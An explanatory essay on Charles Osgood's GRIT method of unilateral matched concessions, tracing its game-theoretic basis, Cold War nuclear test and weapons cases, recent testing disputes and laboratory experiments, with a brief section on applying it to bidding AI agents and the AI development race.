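# Graduated reciprocal restraint: can small matched concessions de-escalate AI competition?

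## What is graduated reciprocal restraint, and what problem was it designed for?

Graduated reciprocal restraint is a method for winding down a rivalry when the two sides do not trust each other enough to sign an agreement. One side makes a concession by giving up a small competitive advantage on its own, publicly explains why, and invites the other to match it with a comparable step, which need not be the same kind. If the other side does, the next step can be larger. The psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known version for the United States and the Soviet Union at the start of the 1960s. He called it GRIT, for *Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction*, which was also the title of a 1960 report from his university, the University of Illinois.

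The method suits escalating contests, in which each side's effort prompts more effort from the other and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

### An escalating contest in numbers

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or push harder. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B pushes |
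|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 5 by pushing and 3 by holding back. If B pushes, A earns 1 by pushing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by pushing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both push and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

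Real planners have reasoned this way. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), an article on why states that want peace still arm, reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, each would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum's writer concluded that Britain should build and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would, which is the top left cell of the table.

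If pushing alone earns 2 instead of 5, because the prize for getting ahead is smaller than the benefit of shared restraint, each side likes mutual restraint best. With these payoffs, each will hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. This is an assurance game. Jervis uses its older name, the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will still chase the rabbit.

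Players in an assurance game need only reassurance to hold back, but reassurance is useless in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who is certain that the other will hold back has even more reason to push ahead.

Repetition moves a contest from the one kind towards the other. Go back to the first table, and suppose that after every round there is a nine-in-ten chance of another, so that the contest lasts ten rounds on average. Give each side two possible policies: push every time, or play tit-for-tat, the rule of holding back first and then copying the other side's last move. These are the expected totals:

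| | B plays tit-for-tat | B always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always pushes** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Over an average of ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 per round, or 30 each. A constant pusher who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining nine, for a total of 14. The tit-for-tat player earns nothing in the first round and finishes with 9. The four outcomes now rank exactly as they do in the Stag Hunt. Jervis makes the point more generally, writing that when players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, the Prisoner's Dilemma can be analysed much like the Stag Hunt.

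The effect depends on how long the interaction is likely to last. If there is only a 50% chance of another round, constantly pushing against tit-for-tat earns 6 points, the same as restraint. Even with a long horizon, mutual pushing can persist because neither side gains by changing course alone. Two sides that both push earn 10 points each, while a side that switches to tit-for-tat alone earns 9. To escape, one side must accept that loss first, with no guarantee that the other will reciprocate.

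### Why sides that want to stop keep going

This can happen even if neither side is greedy. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy big enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a large fleet before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the Germans knew that in any quarrel their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet.

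In Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side pushes (the 0 in the first table). He says cooperation becomes more likely if both sides gain more from mutual restraint or less from mutual pushing, if a side gains less by pushing alone or loses less by holding back alone, or if each side comes to expect more cooperation from the other. A small concession limits the loss from holding back alone and gives the other side some evidence for expecting cooperation. Jervis adds that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other does and then respond.

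People often disagree about how large the loss would be, even when they agree on the rest of the table. Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

### Osgood's proposal

Osgood argued from psychology, without payoff tables. The Harvard Crimson reported his October 1961 talk to Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He said that each belligerent step drew another in return, and that each side's behaviour confirmed the other's picture of it as a bogeyman. He thought disarmament negotiations looked futile in that atmosphere, but because each side copied the other's threats so quickly, he hoped it might copy peaceful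 moves too. His working definition of a unilateral initiative was a peaceful activity that "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". Withdrawing from some foreign bases would qualify, as would turning the American early-warning system into a two-way mechanism to show that the United States did not mean to strike first.

Osgood (1962), in *An alternative to war or surrender*, turned the idea into a policy. The American Conservative's *How Trump Can Break the Iran Logjam*, a 2026 opinion piece proposing to apply the book to Iran, quotes its central idea that the arms spiral "may offer the model for its own reversal". Other writers on disarmament saw the same possibility. A 1965 article, *Unilateral Initiatives*, starts from the observation that no international agreement had produced the arms race, since each side had armed on its own in response to the other.

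Two decades later, Osgood (1983) explained this reversal in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*. He wrote that deliberate escalation has four features: one side starts without the other's consent, each step pushes the opponent to respond, the steps are graded in size, and the process raises tension. GRIT keeps the first three but aims to lower tension. He then gave ten rules in three groups, paraphrased below.

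To stay secure:

1. Never let a concession reduce the ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation.
2. Never let a concession cripple the ability to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response. Start in the regions of least tension and work towards the most tense.
3. Scale the risk of each step to the answers received so far.
4. Vary the field and the place.

To draw an answer:

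5. Design and present each step so that the wish to reduce tension is plainly sincere.
6. Announce each step some time before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy.
7. Invite an answer, in some form.

To prove good faith:

8. Carry out every announced step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything.
9. Keep going for a considerable period, even with no answer.
10. Make each step as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible.

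Osgood held that a policy cannot combine conciliation with threats, because they provoke incompatible reactions and each destroys the other's credibility. Rule 5 therefore requires a complete shift of policy, clearly signalled at the outset. The notice period in rule 6 keeps a sudden move from unsettling the opponent. Osgood also warned against opening with a large, abrupt move, which the opponent might take for a loss of nerve and an invitation to press harder. Making concessions in different fields spreads the risk, so that no single region or weapon system is weakened much, and gives the opponent more ways to respond.

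Rule 7 invites the opponent to respond without demanding it, because naming the exact response expected would imply a penalty for failing to give it. Osgood also believed that nothing makes an opponent more conciliatory than its own choice to respond, and a demand would undermine that effect.

Rules 3 and 9 are in tension. Under rule 3, a side can take bigger steps if the other matches its concessions, and takes further steps "of about the same magnitude of risk" if the other does not respond. Under rule 9, the steps continue regardless, which Osgood compared to steady pounding on a nail. None of the ten rules sets a condition in advance for ending or reversing the concessions. Rules 1 and 2 come closest, by setting a minimum for the country's defences. A series of small unmatched steps can still add up to a large one, so the general method, in which a side goes further only if the other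 does, is stricter than GRIT.

### How the rules changed

The list grew over time. An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from the 1962 book: scale the risk to the opponent's responses, diversify, be sincere, announce publicly with an invitation to respond, persist, and keep each initiative unpredictable until its announcement. The 1983 list keeps all but the rule about unpredictability, which was a slightly odd fit for a method meant to calm a nervous opponent.

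Sarah Bidgood, a nuclear arms-control specialist writing in 2021, notes that a 1980 article by Osgood set out ten criteria, which put much more emphasis than before on protecting the side that moves first from a rival who takes the concession and gives nothing back. The ten rules of 1983 are very probably the same ten, and the first four come under the heading of security. The change was more of emphasis than of principle, since the 1962 book already held that no concession should cripple the country's ability to resist aggression, as the American Conservative piece reports.

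### What it is not

People confuse GRIT with three other policies.

Tit-for-tat is the strategy most similar to graduated reciprocal restraint, but because it only copies, it never takes the first step out of a feud. If two tit-for-tat players in the first table are both already pushing, each will copy the other's push for the rest of the contest, at 1 point a round. (Forgiving versions, which occasionally let a push go unanswered, exist for this reason.) Holding back once is not quite enough either. If A does so and then goes back to tit-for-tat, B copies A's restraint in the next round while A copies B's earlier push. The two then take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 2.5 points a round, where steady restraint would bring 3. To reach steady restraint, A has to hold back twice in a row, the second time before seeing B's response to the first. Osgood reached a similar conclusion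 by different reasoning. According to The American Conservative, he wanted a president to be willing to make a second concession even if the first brought nothing.

Unilateral disarmament means giving up weapons whatever the other side does. Osgood treated the nuclear arsenal as a base of security from which a country could take limited risks, provided it kept only the minimum needed for deterrence and made clear that the weapons were for retaliation. He still expected to be accused of advocating unilateral disarmament, and wrote of "shrieks of incredulity from hawks" and worry from doves. He answered that escalation carries the greatest risk, that standing still at a high level of tension is also risky, and that each step in GRIT carries only a small risk. This answer holds for any single step but is weaker for a long series of unmatched steps, where rule 9 takes GRIT some way towards unilateral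 disarmament.

A negotiated treaty binds both sides to agreed terms, but neither has to move until they agree, which can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT II, a treaty limiting missiles and bombers, from 1972 to 1979, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Four Approaches to the Arms Race* (1981) records that it was still unratified two years later. Bargaining can also intensify the competition it is meant to end. By the Federation's account, the Carter administration committed itself to a new land-based missile, the MX, partly to improve the treaty's prospects. Osgood described both SALT agreements as agreements to increase nuclear capabilities. He thought GRIT might supply the momentum that talks lacked, but he did not offer it as a replacement for them, and the book describes it as "more like courtship than marriage". The case he cited most warmly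 was the thaw between Washington and Moscow that followed President Kennedy's speech of June 1963.

### Two contests around AI

The same structure now appears in two settings that Osgood could not have had in mind. One is competition between AI agents that act for other people, for instance by bidding in an auction or negotiating a contract. Such an agent is a delegate, the person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the limits the principal sets on what it may do or give up are its mandate. Two agents that keep outbidding each other can leave both principals paying more than necessary. But a delegate that makes a concession gives up its principal's advantage. A president who halts a weapons programme answers to an electorate, yet has broad authority to decide how much to risk. A bidding agent can act only within its mandate, and a mandate to get the best price may not allow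 a first concession that might bring nothing in return.

The other contest is the competition among companies and states to build more capable AI. Here a side would mostly concede speed, or money and computing power. It is unclear which of the tables above fits this contest, and the answer affects whether small concessions could work. If the first developer to reach some level of capability wins permanently, there are no later rounds in which to respond to a push, and a rival's restraint is an opportunity to get ahead. If the developers expect to compete for years, and each would slow down if it could be sure the others would too, a small concession could help.

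## Did it reduce tension between the nuclear powers?

In four Cold War cases, the United States or the Soviet Union showed restraint first, though one of these predates Osgood's proposal. A fifth case, from 2022, involves anti-satellite weapons. Bidgood counts two of the five as GRIT: Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Neither president seems to have applied Osgood's rules one by one, so the cases are better evidence about unilateral concessions in general than about his specific method.

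### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. Moscow gave up little by making the offer, because it had just completed a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of past dealings between Washington and its rivals, many hurried tests followed before the halt took effect seven months later. President Eisenhower also wanted a ban. The American diplomat Goodby recounts that Eisenhower proposed technical talks in 1958 on how to verify one, and that August he offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations opened.

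The testing halt began in early November 1958 and lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no commitment to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and two months later it set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed testing, underground, within about two weeks of the first Soviet test.

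The unverified moratorium held for nearly three years between two states that deeply distrusted each other, but the way it ended was damaging. A test series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had been getting ready while the diplomats talked. Goodby notes that Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to keep seeking a complete ban, so Moscow broke the moratorium while the president wanted an agreement. American officials were still citing the episode 24 years later.

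### Kennedy's speech and the test ban of 1963

Kennedy made his own first move on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow in July to seek an early agreement on a complete test ban. According to Time's *Foreign Relations*, published that month, he had begun planning a "positive" speech several months earlier because he thought the Cold War had reached a stalemate and sensed growing discouragement abroad.

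Kennedy's promise not to test in the atmosphere was a small concession. Both powers had finished large series of atmospheric tests at the end of 1962, Kennedy kept the right to test underground, and the promise would lapse as soon as another country tested in the atmosphere.

The Soviet Union responded quickly to Kennedy's speech. Soviet newspapers printed it, the government stopped jamming most Western broadcasts, and Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up the "hot line" between their capitals. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

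The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave the episode its name in his article "The Kennedy Experiment". He saw it as a real but partial test of the theory that gestures alone can reduce hostility. Most of the gestures mattered for their psychological effect, and neither side gave up anything it could not take back. By autumn the exchange was slowing. Its speed had alarmed some NATO allies and part of the American public, and Kennedy was killed in November.

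Etzioni's account stops too early, according to an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center by the son of George Bunn, an American arms-control official of the period. Under President Johnson, the two sides later made reciprocal cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in the number of troops facing each other in central Europe. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard site on relations with Russia, the governments neither negotiated these steps in detail nor verified them, but they consulted informally on each before announcing it. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

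The speech may not have caused any of this. One rival explanation is that the treaty already suited both sides. A writer in The New York Review of Books doubted that public fear of fallout would have produced it alone, and also credited the shock of the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race so that he could raise living standards at home. Another explanation is that the treaty avoided a technical obstacle. Earlier talks had stalled over how to detect underground explosions. The treaty left those out, so the parties could monitor compliance without on-site inspection, as a column at Itemlive (2013) points out.

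Shared interest does not fully explain the treaty, because both governments had an interest in a test ban in 1961 too, and the Soviet Union resumed testing anyway. But the Cuban crisis came between 1961 and the speech, and the sequence of events cannot separate the effects of the two. The most defensible reading is that Kennedy deserves credit for the timing. Both governments had reasons to settle, and a small public step let each learn that the other did too. The treaty followed the speech by eight weeks, after five years of talks.

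Kennedy's initiative is less clearly linked to Osgood than some accounts imply. According to Russia Matters, it drew on Osgood's ideas. Bidgood found *An Alternative to War or Surrender* listed in Kennedy's papers, but that doesn't prove Kennedy read it. One of the entries records that a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent it in. Osgood did not join an advisory board of the government's arms-control agency until 1964.

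Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere again. Both kept testing underground for nearly three decades, so the treaty did more to protect public health than to slow weapons development.

### Nineteen months without an answer, 1985 to 1987

On 28 July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President Reagan that his country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped as well. The United States did not stop, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times and kept it until an American test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during those 19 months. Bidgood and Revill (2026) reconstruct the episode from declassified records in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The halt is the closest case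 in the nuclear record to Osgood's advice to keep going for a considerable time without a reply.

The records show several reasons for the refusal. Many in Reagan's administration distrusted any halt they could not verify. They remembered 1961 and, in the words of Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, were determined "never to be taken in again". They also believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusual number of tests just before stopping. The United States was in the middle of a weapons programme that Reagan had launched in 1981, with new bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched cruise missiles, while the Soviet programme was winding down. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a mutual halt would stop the Americans from catching up. Some officials thought the real target of the Soviet halt was the Strategic Defense Initiative,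 Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. A Soviet paper from the preparations for the 1986 Reykjavik summit gives this some support, as it set out how limits on testing could restrict American work on directed-energy and space weapons.

Both sides made matters worse by the way they presented their offers. Gorbachev's letter reached Washington one day before his public announcement, and Matlock later wrote that Moscow gave such short notice when it expected no agreement. The Americans rushed out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada so that they could announce it "as a counter to the Soviet ploy", and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as a distraction.

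A more tactful offer of a testing moratorium would probably not have changed the outcome. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons as long as it and its allies relied on them for deterrence. That gave him a reason to reject any moratorium, however sincere.

The longer-term effects are harder to judge. Experts from the two countries met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. In 1990 the two governments ratified a pair of treaties from the 1970s that capped the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with helping to revive the subject, and they cite the historian Alan Collins, who argues that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western suspicion. But some of the credit belongs to the United States. Measuring tests together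 was an American idea, and in September 1984, before Gorbachev took office, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites.

### The withdrawal of short-range weapons in 1991

Six years later, a far larger American concession drew a Soviet response in eight days. On 27 September 1991, President Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) from its surface ships and attack submarines, take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several missile programmes. He said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union reciprocated, and listed the parallel steps he hoped it would take.

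On 5 October Gorbachev matched the central items and added some of his own, including a one-year halt to nuclear testing and a promise to go 1,000 warheads below the limit in START, the strategic arms treaty the two had signed that July. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, followed the next day. The exchange, which became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, comes closer than any other case to the full pattern of graduated restraint because it went to a second round.

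The best public figures are estimates. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, an analysis for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites work by the Princeton researcher Joshua Handler:

| Tactical nuclear weapons | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000 to 21,700 | 3,590 |

Each side therefore cut its stock by roughly three-quarters or more. Corin estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons left service, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals up to that time, and the figures in the table imply about that many or more.

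The initiatives included no inspections or exchange of data, so nobody could check whether the pledges were kept, and either government could drop its pledges without telling the other. Even the American numbers are confusing. According to Handler, the United States promised to scrap its entire stock of 850 warheads for the Lance missile, but documents released later recorded that it had dismantled 1,170. No precise official figure for the 1991 Soviet stock has appeared in open sources, so the estimate for that year spans a range of almost 7,000 weapons. Accusations of bad faith have occasionally surfaced.

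Soviet weakness explains much of this case. In August 1991 hard-liners held Gorbachev captive in Crimea for three days during a failed coup, and American officials were unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush ordered new proposals in early September, largely because he feared that weapons would go astray as the Soviet Union broke up. Moscow was also running out of money, and a Soviet official estimated that the cuts of 5 October would save about 11 billion roubles. The strongest sceptic is Alexei Arbatov, a Russian parliamentarian and arms-control specialist, who said in 1999 that Russia would have retired the weapons anyway because they were obsolete.

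Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, say that Moscow's motives for accepting closely matched Washington's. An American military study had already recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive and troublesome, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely redundant. Bush needed to cut spending and was ready to act even without a Soviet reply.

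If both governments preferred to cut regardless of what the other did, they were never in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the initiatives solved an easier problem than the one Osgood had in mind. Still, matching was not automatic. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded in his diary that many senior Soviet figures doubted the American offer was genuine and needed persuading. They also considered giving up the whole bomber force, until the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused. Bush went further than his military advisers had recommended. Weakness made the Soviet leadership willing to cut, and Bush's announcement gave it a public reason to do so at once and on a comparable scale.

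Gorbachev's reply also revived the idea of a joint test halt, which Reagan had rejected. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, Gorbachev's new halt, which Yeltsin extended, prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill suspending American tests. The bill became law in October 1992, and the United States had not tested again by early 2026.

### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

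In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, scattering debris across busy orbits. The following April the Biden administration promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind, and invited other states to make the same promise. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France did so before the end of the year, and the total later passed thirty. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the pledge.

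China, India and Russia, the other three states that had destroyed satellites in this way, did not join. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the space-policy specialist Sarah Erickson says that the other major space powers had not reciprocated the pledge, though she sees other value in it. Fifty-four companies from 17 countries have signed a statement supporting such commitments, and in 2025 Italy proposed that states consider a legally binding version.

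The result is poor as a test of graduated restraint. Most of the states that joined had no such missile, so they gave up nothing they were doing. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, so its rivals had little reason to think it was giving up much either. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argues in the same annex that Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible measure more strongly if Washington proposes it than if a third party does. He suggests letting countries outside the rivalry take the lead.

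### What the statistics add

A weakness of these histories is that historians remember the concessions that got an answer. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman instead studied reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China using event data, which are chronological lists of reported acts by one state towards another, each scored on a scale from hostile to cooperative. They tested whether one state's past behaviour helps to predict another's, after allowing for the second state's own past behaviour, and found that it does. The powers tended to return cooperation for cooperation and hostility for hostility, though each also had a strong tendency to go on as before.

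This supports one of Osgood's premises, that the behaviour of rivals is linked. It does not show that a first concession during a feud will be reciprocated, because two states answering hostility with hostility would produce the same kind of correlation. An outside shock such as the Cuban crisis can also push both states in the same direction at once and look like an exchange. Goldstein and Freeman credited the Soviet moratorium only with improving the Soviet image among the American public, US allies and a few members of Reagan's administration.

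### Testing and missile limits in 2025 and 2026

The testing halts of the early 1990s became a nearly worldwide practice. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India and Pakistan have each kept a moratorium since their 1998 tests, despite repeated crises. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban testing permanently, had 179 parties by September 2026. It has never entered into force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was mirroring the American position.

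The practice is now under strain. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test on an "equal basis" with its rivals. TRT World's *Fresh US nuclear tests may unleash dangerous 'domino effect': Russia* reports that Christopher Yeaw, a senior American arms-control official, repeated this in February 2026 and said that equality meant responding to a standard that others had already set. Washington accuses Russia of secret low-yield tests and China of an underground explosion on 22 June 2020. The Romanian report *Rusia amenință SUA că reluarea testelor nucleare poate declanșa un „efect de*, from Digi24, gives the alleged Chinese yield as ten tonnes, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Both countries deny the charges. Yeaw said that the United States did not plan to return to multi-megaton tests in the atmosphere.

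Testing on an "equal basis" is tit-for-tat in response to what one side believes the other has done. Nuclear explosions of a few tonnes are very hard to detect from outside, so a moratorium can break down over suspicion alone. Losey's *Experts* (2025), in Defense News, reports that specialists expect other countries to follow if the United States tests, and to gain more from testing because they have more to learn. Russia's ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva warned of a "domino effect". Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), published for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports that Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force. In early September 2026, UN officials were still describing a resumption of testing as something to prevent.

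Russia has also tried unilateral limits on missiles. In February 2019, as the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles collapsed, President Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. This did not persuade the United States and its allies, who held that Russia had already broken the treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich argues that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but concedes that Russia may have lacked the capacity to build more missiles. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic arsenals, for a year after it expired in February 2026. Stefanovich wrote that both sides still seemed to be observing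 those limits informally as of March 2026.

### What separated the matched concessions from the unmatched

Analysts usually point to some mix of parity between the rivals, steps that outsiders can see, leaders strong enough to deliver, and steps that are easy to reverse. A table can compare the five cases on three of these factors.

| Concession | Rival's answer | Similar stage of weapons development? | Visible from outside? | Easy to reverse? |
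|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958 | Matched; held almost three years | Yes, after a rush of tests | Large tests, yes | Yes |
| Atmospheric test halt, 1963 | Matched; treaty in eight weeks | Yes, both had just tested | Yes | Yes, before the treaty |
| Test halt, 1985 | Not matched | No, US mid-programme | Mostly | Yes |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Matched in eight days | Yes, both build-ups largely over | Barely | Only until destruction |
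| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Matched by allies, not rivals | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

Parity in arsenal size explains the results poorly. Concessions succeeded in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in weapons that could reach the other's territory, and in 1991, when the Soviet Union held at least twice as many tactical weapons. The 1985 concession failed, although the strategic balance was much closer to even. The stage of each side's weapons programme is a better explanation. Each side matched the other's concessions when both had recently finished building or testing, so that each gave up about as much by stopping. Bidgood and Revill reach a similar view from a smaller set of cases, and suggest waiting for the present round of nuclear modernisation to level off before trying again.

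The ability to verify a concession had less influence on whether the other side matched it than on what happened afterwards. The United States could see that the large Soviet nuclear tests had stopped in 1985 and still refused to follow, while in 1991 each side accepted the other's promises about stored warheads that it could not count. Once a concession has been matched, the main danger is hidden cheating. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons, and the United States later opened a converted facility to a Soviet minister. Moscow signed the resulting convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

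Every leader who moved first had the power to carry out the step. Bush left his officials in no doubt that he would proceed, and Gorbachev had put his own people into the main foreign-policy posts by 1985. The leaders who had to respond were in more varied positions. Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to deal with Moscow at all, whereas Gorbachev, although he was within three months of losing office, could tell doubtful generals that matching Bush would save money. Relations between the governments mattered too. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a fair amount of trust must already exist for the other side to read a concession correctly, which is a problem for a method designed for rivals who have none. In Chalmers and Kortunov's *A UK–Russian Conversation on Arms Control, Strategic Stability and Ukraine*, Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute says that binding agreements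 came only after tension had already fallen, and he sees GRIT as a way to lower it beforehand. The exchange of 1963 fits his account best, since it began only eight months after the two countries had come close to war.

A concession that is easy to reverse protects the side that moves first, which is why Kennedy could risk making his offer. It also gives the other side a reason for doubt, because a halt to testing can end overnight, as it did in 1961. Bidgood and Revill therefore advise states that want a response to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to undo. Bush's 1991 concession was both low-risk and hard to undo, because he permanently gave up some weapons that his military no longer wanted.

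## What have experiments with human subjects found?

Psychologists have tested Osgood's idea in the laboratory since the 1960s, mostly with versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma played over a few dozen rounds. An experimenter can give some subjects an opponent who makes concessions and others an opponent who doesn't, then compare the results. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, since nobody can observe how 1963 would have gone without Kennedy's speech. Subjects generally respond well to GRIT, but it is less certain whether it does better than simpler ways of being friendly.

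### Pairs left to themselves

In *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues paired 128 male college students for 55 rounds of a game modelled on an arms race. Each player had 20 tokens, white side up, and could turn over as many as he liked in each round. For half the pairs, the white sides showed missiles and the blue sides showed factories. The other pairs played with plain poker chips.

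Each token a player turned cost him one unit and gave his partner two. If both turned all 20, each earned 20 units, and if neither turned any, both earned nothing. A player who turned all 20 while his partner turned none lost 20 units, and the partner gained 40. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a player can make a concession as small as a single token.

By the last five rounds, 26 pairs ("Doves") were disarming almost completely, 17 ("Hawks") were hardly disarming at all, and 21 ("Mugwumps") were somewhere in between. Average scores on five personality traits did not distinguish the groups, although pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to become Doves. The missile and factory labels made no difference to the totals. One committed campaigner for disarmament kept rearming at his partner's expense, and explained afterwards that he could not resist the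 chance of a large gain.

Over the first five rounds, future Doves turned an average of 8.5 tokens, against 4.8 for future Hawks and 4.2 for future Mugwumps. In 10 of the 26 Dove pairs, but only two Hawk pairs and two Mugwump pairs, exactly one player turned more than half of his tokens over those rounds. A single early round in which both players made large concessions was a strong sign that a pair would end up cooperating. Pilisuk and colleagues concluded, however, that a unilateral initiative does not produce a cooperative pair unless the other player reciprocates quickly.

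This goes against Osgood's advice to keep going for a long time without an answer, though the game was a poor test of that advice. Hawks who made early concessions mostly gave up within ten rounds. Some Mugwump pairs came closer to testing it. In rounds six to ten, one player in these pairs often made all the large concessions, and the pairs had still not settled into cooperation by round 55. But the experimenters did not assign anyone to be generous. Two people already inclined to cooperate will both make concessions and return them, so early concessions may have been more a sign that a pair would cooperate than a cause of it.

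The players could not talk to each other, and a concession without an explanation is easy to misread. One subject said of his partner, "At first I thought he was stupid letting me win like that." He saw only later that the partner wanted him to turn over more factories too, so that both could win. Osgood's rules about announcing a step and inviting an answer address this problem.

Pace also mattered. Half the pairs began with 15 slow rounds, in which each player reached his decision through 20 separate moves of no more than two tokens each. His partner saw only the final result, and the payoffs were the same as in ordinary rounds. Even so, these pairs were more likely to become Doves than pairs that began with 40 rounds of single moves. The researchers suspected that the slower pace gave players time to rethink the contest, but they also allowed that someone who starts fully armed and gets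 20 chances to disarm may find it hard to keep doing nothing.

### Scripted opponents

Experimenters replaced one player with a script to separate the effect of a strategy from the inclinations of the person using it. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 subjects, half of them women, played 30 rounds against a simulated player. The simulated player held back half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it either continued as before or switched to GRIT, announcing a conciliatory strategy and carrying it out, with some retaliation. It held back every time in the last ten.

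Some subjects chose before the simulated player, some after it and some at the same time. Those who chose second could take advantage of a concession without risk, while those who chose first had to trust the announcement.

*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) compared GRIT with more demanding alternatives than an opponent who continues to hold back half the time. The study classified 87 subjects as cooperators or competitors and used the same three blocks of ten rounds, but in the middle block the simulated player followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat or held back every time. Both kinds of subject responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

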